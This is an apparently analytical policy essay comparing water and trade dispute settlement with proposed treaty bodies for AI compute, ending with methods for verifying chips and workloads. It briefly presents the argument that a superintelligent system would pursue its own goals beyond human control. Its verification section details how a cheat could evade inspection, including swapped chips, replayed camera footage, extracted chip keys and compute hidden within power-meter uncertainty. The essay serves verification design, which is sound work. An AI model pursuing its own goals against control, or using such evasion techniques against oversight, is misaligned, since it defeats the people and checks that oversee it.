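India argues in its Thimphu embassy's *The Indus waters treaty* (2026) that the treaty requires the stages to follow one another. On this reading, a technical disagreement goes to the expert and becomes a dispute only if it falls outside the expert's list of subjects or the expert decides that it is a dispute. The order of the stages gives this argument some support, and India also had a practical concern, because one body could approve a dam that the other rejected. But the treaty lets the court decide all questions about its own competence, and in July 2023 the court unanimously rejected six Indian objections.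 Without that clause, any defendant could end a case by denying that the judges had jurisdiction, but the clause also makes the judges rule on their own authority, which was never likely to convince India.

The court offered to coordinate its work with Lino's. India opposed this, and Lino declined in May 2023, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court*.

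Two years later the court held that an expert's decision binds both states and any court, but only for the plant in question. The court's reading of the treaty, however, binds later experts and courts, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). The court also held that India must follow the treaty's design limits strictly, even where good engineering practice would suggest a different design.

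Pondage illustrates why this line is hard to keep. The treaty allows twice the storage that a plant needs to produce its reliable minimum of power when the river is low. In a simplified daily cycle, that need is

storage = low river flow × time the turbines stand idle

With a flow of 100 cubic metres a second and turbines that run 12 hours a day, the plant stores 4.32 million cubic metres and is allowed room for twice that, 8.64 million. If India plans bigger turbines that use the same water in six hours, the limit rises to 12.96 million. The law sets the formula, but the running hours and turbine size are engineering forecasts, so whoever supplies them largely controls the result. The court therefore ruled in May 2026 that these forecasts must match how the plant will really operate and not inflate the storage, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders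 Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

### A ruling against an absent state

Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and put the Indus treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ends its support for cross-border terrorism. The court decided in June 2025 that India's move did not affect its competence. In April 2026 it held a hearing on the treaty's status, and India did not answer the invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026).

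On 31 August 2026 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) explains their reasoning. They found that the treaty has no clause letting one side suspend it. Sovereignty did not excuse India, because states must keep the treaties they have made, much as the *Wimbledon* judges held in 1923. Even if Pakistan did sponsor terrorism, that would not breach an agreement about water. The arbitrators also found that population growth, energy needs and climate change had not altered India's obligations radically enough to release it.

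The court also issued an interim order barring India from pouring concrete for Ratle's dam wall or power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which he expects in July 2027. India had planned to pour most of the concrete before then, and reinforced concrete is very hard to remove. India must also report any change to its construction schedule. The court refused two other requests from Pakistan, including one to declare that India was building at its own risk, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026).

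India rejected the entire ruling the same day, calling the court "illegally constituted" and saying the ruling would not affect its projects, according to The Tribune's *‘Illegal body’: India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters Treaty ruling*. On 20 November its foreign ministry repeated that there was "absolutely no change", according to *'Absolutely no change': India reiterates stand on Indus Waters Treaty*. Two days later a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi offered to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him, according to Nhân Dân's Vietnamese report *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước nước sông*.

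India's refusal to take part does not change the ruling's legal force, because India consented when it ratified the treaty. But the court has nobody to send to Ratle to enforce the ruling. *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (Krishnan, 2026) reports opinions from both countries. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, a South Asia analyst, thinks nothing material changes for India. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, thinks the ruling gives Pakistan a "moral edge" even though it may be impossible to implement. Uttam Kumar Sinha, who works at a defence institute in New Delhi, expects Pakistan to use it in international forums.

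A ruling is also less persuasive when one party is absent. The arbitrators tried to compensate by questioning Pakistan closely, ordering it to produce documents and reading India's statements in earlier cases. But the only dam they visited was on the Pakistani side, and nobody cross-examined Pakistan's engineers on India's behalf. The arbitrators refused some of Pakistan's requests, which suggests that they did not simply accept its case. This process is probably good enough for a question of treaty law, but it would be much weaker for a disputed measurement inside an Indian plant.

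The treaty has no penalties, and Pakistan is downstream, so it cannot withhold water in return. So far India has gained mainly leverage rather than water, because it would need years to build the canals and reservoirs to divert the western rivers.

### How the WTO prices a breach

Trading partners usually have something to withhold from each other. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, a state that thinks another has broken the trade rules must first ask for talks. If the talks do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three people. If the two sides do not agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can have the WTO's Director-General appoint them.

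The WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, formally set up the panel, adopt its report and authorise any retaliation. They can refuse only by consensus, which would have to include the state that wants the decision, so the losing state cannot block it by voting against it.

A panel cannot strike down a national law. It can only conclude that the law breaks WTO rules and recommend that the state bring it into line. The state gets a "reasonable period" to comply, as a guideline no more than 15 months. If it does not, the winner may suspend "concessions", usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, and if the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it. In a typical case they estimate

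harm per year = export revenue expected without the unlawful measure − actual export revenue

A country that would have sold a million cattle at $1,000 each, but sold 800,000 at $950, has lost $240 million.

Something similar happened to Canada and Mexico when an American law required shops to label meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meatpackers had to keep foreign animals separate, so they bought fewer of them or paid less. Canada and Mexico complained in December 2008, won in 2012, and won again in May 2015 after the United States replaced the rule with another unlawful one. Canada asked for permission to retaliate by about C$3.07 billion a year, and Mexico by $713 million. On 7 December 2015 the arbitrators allowed C$1.05 billion and $228 million. They counted only lost exports, not the lower prices that Canadian and Mexican farmers received at home.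 Congress repealed the labelling rules for beef and pork 11 days later, before either country raised a tariff.

The threat of retaliation worked, but only after seven years, and the United States paid nothing for those years because WTO retaliation is not retroactive. In the earlier deterrence calculation, the loss *L* is limited to the harm done to the victim, even if the violator's gain *G* is larger. A state that values its breach highly enough can accept the retaliation, as the European Union did when it kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after arbitrators in 1999 let the United States retaliate by $116.8 million a year.

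The effect of retaliation also depends on the size of the country retaliating. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American limits on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Higher tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antigua's own consumers, and the United States did not open its market.

### How one member stopped the appeals

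Until 2019, the losing side in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges with four-year terms, three of whom heard each case. No single WTO member could block a ruling, but WTO members had to fill vacancies by consensus, so any one of them could block an appointment. The United States did so from 2017. In December 2019 two terms ended, leaving one judge, too few to hear new cases. The Appellate Body has had no judges since November 2020.

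American governments of both parties complained that the judges invented obligations, treated their past rulings as precedent and missed the 90-day deadline for appeals. The last complaint was plainly true, and the others had some support among trade lawyers. But the American remedy, blocking the appointment of new judges, went far beyond these complaints. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing member can now block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges. This restored the veto over rulings that the founders had removed. Indonesia made such an appeal in December 2022, after the European Union won a case about its export ban on nickel ore.

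The European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others responded in 2020 with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, using an article of the Dispute Settlement Understanding that lets two states send any dispute to arbitration if both agree. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025, and the arrangement now covers more than 50 WTO members, including the European Union's 27 states. The United States and India have not joined.

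To avoid the empty Appellate Body, the side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before it publishes its report, and then has 20 days to file the appeal. Three arbitrators, picked by rotation from a standing pool of ten, have 90 days to decide, and can ask the parties to agree to an extension. Their award is final without a vote, and if the loser does not comply, the winner can retaliate under the usual WTO rules.

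Only a few cases have reached appeal arbitration. In December 2022 arbitrators largely upheld the European Union's complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. In July 2025 they overturned part of a panel report that had favoured China in a dispute with the European Union over telecoms patents, and gave China 90 days to comply. The small number does not mean much by itself, since states that know an appeal will end in a binding award have more reason to settle or accept the panel's report.

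### What kept cases alive

Advance consent worked as intended in both systems. Neither India nor the United States could block a case by objecting at the start, and both still had rulings against them years after they had turned against the judges. The failures came from appointments. Drawing lots allowed the Indus umpires to be chosen without India's help, but only after the Bank stopped waiting. The WTO had a similar default for panels but none for appeals, which collapsed. The interim arrangement has a standing pool of arbitrators, but the participating governments still fill it by consensus.

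Technical experts can handle questions of fact and arbitrators questions of law, but this division works better when it isn't strict. Lafitte had to interpret the treaty, and the court had to understand turbines. It matters more whose decision prevails if the two conflict, and the treaty left this so unclear that the court was still explaining it 65 years later.

Deadlines are useful only if something happens when they expire. If India did not appoint an arbitrator within 30 days, the court could form without one. The Appellate Body often ignored its 90-day deadline, and the only consequence was another complaint from the United States.

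Enforcement by the parties worked when the winner could hurt the loser without hurting itself too much and the loser wanted to keep trading. Canada's case met both conditions, Antigua's did not meet the first, and Pakistan has no enforcement procedure.

### Limits of the comparison with security agreements

Water and trade disputes are mostly about published or measurable things, such as a dam's drawings, a river's flow or a tariff schedule. Inspectors under a security agreement, by contrast, work with secrets, and a state may choose to lose a case rather than show the arbitrators its evidence.

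Retaliation in kind would also do more damage to a security agreement than to a trade agreement. When Canada threatens to tax American goods, the rest of the two countries' trade agreement survives. But if one state exceeds a limit on weapons or AI training and the other responds by exceeding it too, the limit is gone. Parties to a security agreement would have to retaliate by withholding something else, such as trade or technology.

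Trade arbitrators can calculate the value of lost cattle sales and let the winner recover roughly that amount every year from then on. They could hardly put a monetary value on a lost military advantage, and the advantage might be gone before the case ended. The order about concrete at Ratle is a closer model for AI compute because it is meant to prevent the irreversible step while the expert is still working, though it is one of the orders India has said it will ignore.

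States have never fully handed over questions of national security, even in trade. WTO rules let a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' claim that this exception covered its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

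## 2023 to 2026: proposed bodies for AI compute and their powers

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international bodies for AI compute. Most would go beyond verification and arbitration by setting standards, changing thresholds or deciding which training runs may go ahead. Few proposals give arbitrators any role, and the two with full treaty texts leave disputes to a council of governments.

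### Certifying states instead of companies

In August 2023, Robert Trager and several co-authors proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The organization would certify states, not companies or AI projects, if their oversight of AI met international standards. Its members would enforce this by refusing to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and they could also stop selling those states chips.

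Because such an organisation leaves national regulators to oversee companies, it would struggle to detect cheating by a government. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a secret military training run.

Trager returned to the idea in December 2026 with a plan for starting quickly. A summit declaration would be enough to found the organisation, as it was for the Financial Action Task Force, which has grown from 16 members to 40 and whose standards about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply. Trager thinks an AI version could exist within months, and that Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. Members would have a lot to withhold, since the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply chipmaking materials.

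Laws are public, so Trager's organisation would not need to visit the United States to check whether it requires companies to report AI incidents. It could check whether companies comply by collecting data from leading developers and from the firms that supply them with computing power. These methods work best on private companies. A government that trained a model on its own chips would have to report on itself, as governments would have done under Gromyko's first proposal of 1946.

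Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combined certification with inspection. National regulators would do most of the work. They would require a risk assessment before each of the largest training runs, and in time might have to approve the run. They would also audit data centres and could stop companies from releasing dangerous models. An International AI Agency would make these national systems consistent and monitor them. Belfield's path to it has five phases:

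1. Governments run the first tests of frontier models.
2. National AI safety institutes develop their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to develop safeguards.
4. Monitoring of compliance with the safeguards begins.
5. Inspectors try out audits and inspections of data centres.

Under this plan, each state keeps the power to license training runs. But Belfield also proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. By certifying a state or refusing to, the agency would then decide whether that state could import those chips, which is close to licensing in effect.

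Belfield expected the threat to work because so few companies make the necessary parts. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the threat works only on countries that import chips. It would have little effect on the United States, and a shrinking effect on China as Chinese companies learn to make their own chips.

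China would also have reason to doubt that the agency was neutral. The agency would grow out of cooperation among allies, and Belfield wanted the United States and its allies to train frontier models together in a separate joint project. That project would reach agreements with adversaries only in its last phase.

### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, would put the two rivals in charge from the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI much more capable than humans would cause human extinction, and want a halt that could last decades. They accept that governments are not yet willing to agree to one. The drawbacks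 they list include the loss of the American lead in AI, the risk that inspections leak secrets and some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. The rules for training depend on its size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
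- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.
- Further training of an existing model has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example, which needed 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, would reach 10^24 in about 23 hours, and 1,000 chips would reach it in 29 days.

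With so little time to react, enforcing the treaty depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state must bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors can watch it continuously. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

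Companies would keep their chips, unlike the owners of dangerous plants under the American plan of 1946. In most other ways, the Technical Body would have wide administrative authority. It would approve every transfer of AI chips and keep a list of the techniques that developers may use in monitored runs. It could order a pause in a run and classify research as controlled or banned. The Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

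Scher and colleagues restrict research to keep the thresholds from weakening. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP carried out *n* years from now would achieve as much as a run today of

3^*n* × 10^24 FLOP

This is nine times as much after two years and 100 times as much after just over four years. By then, a run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no permission, would match a run that the treaty now forbids.

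Inspectors also do not have to prove what a developer intended, because the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The consultants of 1946 wanted a similar "red light", which would also have come from a ban.

### When inspectors change the rules

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related treaty text, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. The draft has almost the same limits on training but a different governing structure. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, a Technical Secretariat and an Executive Council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the Executive Council, and the conference would elect the other ten members.

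Both drafts let the technical staff update their verification methods, subject to Council oversight. The methods include cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips. Some of this is ordinary administration, since a treaty that specified the type of camera would soon be out of date. But the staff may also restrict the speed of chips or the connections between them, so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones. If the staff conclude that they cannot tell what a set of chips is doing with their current methods, the owner must switch the chips off.

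The staff could therefore shut down a data centre whose owner had broken no rule, based on their opinion of their own instruments. This power turns verification into control. Under the IAEA's 1965 rules, the agency could ask a state to stop running a plant only with an explicit decision of the Board.

If delay would create a security risk, the head of either technical body could also immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. There is a good case for giving someone this power when a forbidden run can take less than a day, but it is a power to make rules, which a body limited to verification and arbitration would lack.

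After those 30 days, the draft by Scher and colleagues would give each Council member a veto, so neither the United States nor China could have a new threshold imposed on it. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, a majority of the Council members present and voting could set a new threshold. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower the cap for every state in the treaty, including the United States and China.

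The position of the smaller states is reversed for amendments to the main text. *If Anyone Builds It* lets any member block an amendment. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, so the United States and China could change the treaty's terms for France or Brazil without asking either country. Those states would have consented to this procedure by joining, but it would give them a strong political reason not to join.

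Both drafts also fail the earlier test for licensing, because neither lets a state lawfully go ahead if the inspectors object. *If Anyone Builds It* is slightly more lenient, since a developer may start a declared run if the agency has not replied within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period any number of times.

A body with the power to license runs would settle some disputes that a limited body would need judges to settle. Suppose again that a state trains a model in two rounds. The drafts count the second round as further training, with its own cap of 10^23 FLOP, but leave open whether ten such rounds count separately or together. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve the next round. Inspectors who can only verify cannot withhold approval, so their treaty needs someone to interpret it.

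### Disputes and withdrawal

Neither draft provides for arbitration. Under both, a state that suspects another of a breach must tell that state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The accuser can take the complaint to the Executive Council if that does not settle the matter. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".

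Protective actions include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. A state may take them on its own if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, although the drafts describe them as a last resort. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues require consensus in their Council, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its own territory. An accused state has no such veto at the IAEA or under the Chemical Weapons Convention. To compensate, the Technical Body would pass everything it learns to both countries, which would also use their own intelligence services to check each other.

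If China vetoed an inspection of a suspected site, the United States would have to decide alone whether its evidence was credible enough to justify an attack. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for the Council's ruling, but a council of two rivals may never reach one. A panel with a neutral chair could at least decide the question of fact by a majority.

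In the draft from *If Anyone Builds It*, a majority of the Council can order a challenge inspection even if the accused state objects. The agency in that draft keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it concludes that a run breaks the treaty. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this is safer than sending everything to both rivals, as long as both trust the agency. In both drafts, the host has 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, which is slightly longer than 30,000 chips would need to finish a forbidden run.

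The withdrawal clauses are nearly identical. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it must hand over all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still take protective actions against it.

This would prohibit a state from doing what North Korea did in 2003, when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear facilities. But a state that leaves in order to train larger models is the least likely to give up its chips, and only the threat of force could make it comply. The clause could also discourage states from joining, since they could lawfully leave only by dismantling much of their AI industry.

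### Two inspecting states or a common inspectorate

A treaty between only the United States and China would be simpler to negotiate. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The treaty would therefore cover about 90% of capacity. But for every million H100s' worth of capacity, 100,000 would remain outside the agreement, and the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example needed only 30,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

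Taiwan, the main source of AI chips, would need a special arrangement because it probably could not join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

*Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes a more modest bilateral arrangement. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to limit its training. Inspectors would only have to establish that there were no secret large runs. Of the proposals from this period, it is among the closest to pure verification.

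Such an agreement gives both sides warning and requires them to give up very little. It makes sense as long as neither expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, because a leading state that expected this would have no reason to warn its rival. To work, it would also need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

Rivals have mostly verified arms control agreements by inspecting each other. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, a short research project at Uppsala University, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they did so under 53% of mechanisms, while the treaty's own body was responsible for 26% and an outside body for 21%.

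Institutions ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but handled nine of the 13 challenge verifications, which respond to accusations. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight while preparing an international inspectorate.

These figures show what states have chosen, but not which choice worked better. The United States and the Soviet Union may have inspected each other because they could find no third party that both trusted. The count of 13 is also small. The recommendation also goes beyond the evidence because Chennery and colleagues mean it for governments overseeing AI laboratories, while their data cover states inspecting one another.

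Still, a common body plausibly matters most when one state accuses another, because an accuser that sends its own inspectors has an interest in what they find. The two powers could count each other's chips in routine visits and leave accusations to an international team. Scher and colleagues propose a jointly approved team for challenge inspections, but they would let the two rivals decide whether the team may go.

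### A narrow core with many members

A treaty could also include many states but regulate very little. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) models such a treaty on bank regulation after 2008. Governments agreed on common rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and left the rest of banking to each country. Binding AI rules would likewise cover only loss of human control and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models that took roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and that show abilities well beyond earlier systems. This compute threshold is at least a hundred times the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues.

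The test of ability has a political advantage because the same rule applies to American, Chinese and open models. But it is much harder to verify than a FLOP count, because "well beyond" is a matter of judgment and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. States would need experts or arbitrators to settle disagreements about a model's ability.

Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and the Global Dialogue to host the negotiations. The plan includes a rule that a limited body would enforce, but it does not propose such a body or assign anyone to inspect data centres. Martin and Kelly (2026) focus more on verification in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They think governments can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

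Countries without large AI industries would need a reason to take part. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, and expects them to reject rules that seem to protect the AI leaders' advantage. In return for accepting the core, they would get help adapting open models and access to shared regional computing centres. This offer resembles the NPT's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, which many of the same countries think the richer states have not kept.

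### Too weak, or as much as rivals will accept?

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues against a limited body on the grounds that governments decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own goals. The article contends that export controls and tests before release would come nowhere near containing such a system, so the only remedy is an international ban. Scher and colleagues add that inspection cannot prevent an open violation, though it can expose a secret one. A state could announce a forbidden run and finish it before other governments had agreed on a response, and the result might be irreversible.

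If the danger is that great, governments should prepare their response in advance, but the inspectorate need not be the one to carry it out. Even the strict agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues leaves the use of force to individual states and lets the United States and China veto the decisions of its bodies. For those two countries, the agreement would work largely as mutual verification, with each deciding for itself how to react. Its broad administrative powers would apply mainly to other countries.

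Supporters of a limited body can answer that a state knows in advance the most it can lose, because no majority can lower the cap later and no rival can refuse permission for a lawful training run. This would meet much of Gromyko's objection to the majority plan of 1947. It may also matter to the United States, whose representative at the UN Security Council rejected centralised international control of AI. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes a similar plan, which would monitor compute only for the most capable systems and leave most others to national law. The plan treats Chinese participation as essential because developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use China's open models.

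But the two powers have not accepted even that much. Foreign inspectors would still work near military computers, and a cap on training would hold back the leader more than its rival. The warning system proposed in War on the Rocks avoids putting the leader at that disadvantage, but it would still bring foreign inspectors near military computers.

Other proposals would not create a treaty body for now. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts from both countries exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no binding commitments. They would keep disputes over export controls out of the talks. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could open their markets only to AI that had passed safety tests and independent audits.

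Both ideas could start soon, and neither requires a rival's permission to enter a data centre. Market access also puts real pressure on companies that want to sell their models abroad. It puts much less pressure on a state that secretly trains a model for its own use, which is what two rivals under a training cap would fear most. Expert talks cannot avoid the hard questions indefinitely, as the test-ban negotiators learned after 1958.

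These approaches can also follow one another. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) thought it too soon to tell which of three options was most feasible: a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime or an international monopoly on advanced AI. They recommended steps that would help with all three. Trager likewise describes the standards body of 2026 as a foundation for later measures, which could include inspection.

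| Proposal | Gather facts | Judge disputes | Make rules | Own or license | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states, as in Trager's plans | Reviews national regulation; the 2026 version adds company data | Decides whether a state meets the standards | Yes, safety standards | No | Members restrict trade |
| International AI Agency, Belfield | Monitors states, later inspects data centres | Certifies national regulation | Develops safeguards | No, national regulators may license | Uncertified states cannot import advanced chips |
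| US-China coalition, Scher and colleagues | Continuous monitoring, plus both powers' intelligence | Council by consensus; no arbitration | Yes, with American and Chinese vetoes | Licenses training runs and chip transfers | Sanctions and surrender of chips; members may use force |
| International Superintelligence Agency, If Anyone Builds It | Continuous monitoring by its own inspectors | Council by majority; no arbitration | Yes, by majority | Licenses training runs and chip transfers | Sanctions and surrender of chips; members may use force |
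| Narrow binding core, Stauffacher | No inspectorate assigned | No judge assigned | UN panel reviews the threshold | No licensing body assigned | No enforcer assigned |
| Mutual inspection without a common body | Each state inspects the other | Each state decides for itself | Only by agreement of both | No | Each state responds alone |

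## How inspectors could check chips and workloads

Suppose a state has accepted a cap on training runs and declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the site draws about 100 megawatts. The operator reports that most of the chips run finished models for users (inference) and that the others train models below the cap. Inspectors have to find out whether the chips are there and whether the reported work accounts for everything the chips did. They also need a way to look for chips that the state never declared.

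The lower the cap, the more exact the inspectors' evidence must be. In a 30-day month, a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, almost the whole site's capacity for the month. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the two draft treaties against superintelligence, takes only about 690,000 chip-hours, or 1% of that capacity. If inspectors could account for 95% of the site's computing, a cheat would have to spread the larger run over about 19 months but could complete five of the smaller runs every month undetected.

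### Counting the chips

The operator first gives the inspectors a list with the serial number and position of every chip. The list commits the state to claims that inspectors can check one by one and compare with the manufacturer's sales records. These checks are needed because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

They can check a random sample instead of all 100,000 chips. If they check *n* of *N* declared chips and *r* are missing, each missing chip escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*. All of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of finding none missing, gives

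*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*r*))

With *N* = 100,000 and β = 0.05, about 300 checks are enough if 1,000 chips are missing, and about 2,950 if 100 are. A thousand chips are worth looking for:

1,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^17 FLOP per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A hundred chips would need about 290 days for the same run, which gives inspectors time for nine monthly visits. A single visit with 300 checks has only a 26% chance of finding at least one of 100 missing chips, but nine visits with a fresh sample each time have a 93% chance.

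Operators often install chips eight to a server, and a cheat would probably remove whole servers. A thousand missing chips would then mean 125 missing servers out of 12,500. The formula again gives about 300 checks, but each check now requires opening a server.

Sampling shows only that the listed chips were probably in place on the day of the visit. The operator may have borrowed some of them from another site, or move them the next morning. Sampling also cannot show what the chips have been computing, or whether the state owns unlisted chips. It works only if inspectors pick the sample themselves and can tell a genuine chip from an older one with a new label.

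Inspectors would seal the racks and install cameras to keep the count valid between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start such physical inspections immediately, because these require access but no new technology. Seals and cameras reveal how often equipment fails and when staff replace it. A cheat could swap chips during a supposed repair or show the camera recorded footage. The IAEA has long experience with such problems, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of its tools for possible use on AI.

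Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe servers around the world that send signals to a chip and time its replies. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This reveals little more than the chip's region, so a secretive state might prefer it to a visit. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can have a different device reply in its place.

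### Reviewing the design

Before inspectors install meters, they need to know where all the power and data enter the building. Ideally, both pass through a few points that inspectors can watch. Inspectors study the building's plans only to make sure that their methods will work there. The IAEA has reviewed plans for the same limited purpose since 1965.

A review of the site's plans can show that the meters cover every connection marked on them. It also reveals how much the state can compute and where the site is vulnerable, which would be useful to an attacker. A dishonest host could leave a cable, a generator or a radio transmitter off the plans, so inspectors have to check them against the building in person. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make these inspections easier for the host to accept.

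### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so the reading from a meter on the power cable should limit how much work could be hidden. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this limit is poor on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because less precise numbers take less energy to multiply.

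Even an inspector who knows the number format of the declared work faces a large uncertainty. In the 16-bit format common in AI, an operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the numbers multiplied. An operator can run the declared work with cheap numbers and claim that they were expensive ones. Each declared operation then leaves up to 1.09 picojoules unexplained, enough for two hidden operations in a simpler format at 0.51 picojoules each. The machine also needs free time for the hidden work. The limit is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

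hidden operations ≤ (unexplained energy from declared work + uncertainty about idle power) ÷ energy per hidden operation

hidden operations ≤ free time × top speed in the hidden format

In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the simpler format runs faster. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to cheat, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while keeping total energy use within what honest work could explain.

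Inspectors could do much better if they re-ran the declared work and measured its energy use themselves. This would lower the worst case to 0.34, and to 0.059 if the hidden work had to be one of two realistic AI computations and the inspectors knew more about the chip's idle power. But they would also have to know the chip's clock speed, and no reliable method of observing it is ready to use. If they don't know the clock speed, re-running the work barely improves on the original limit.

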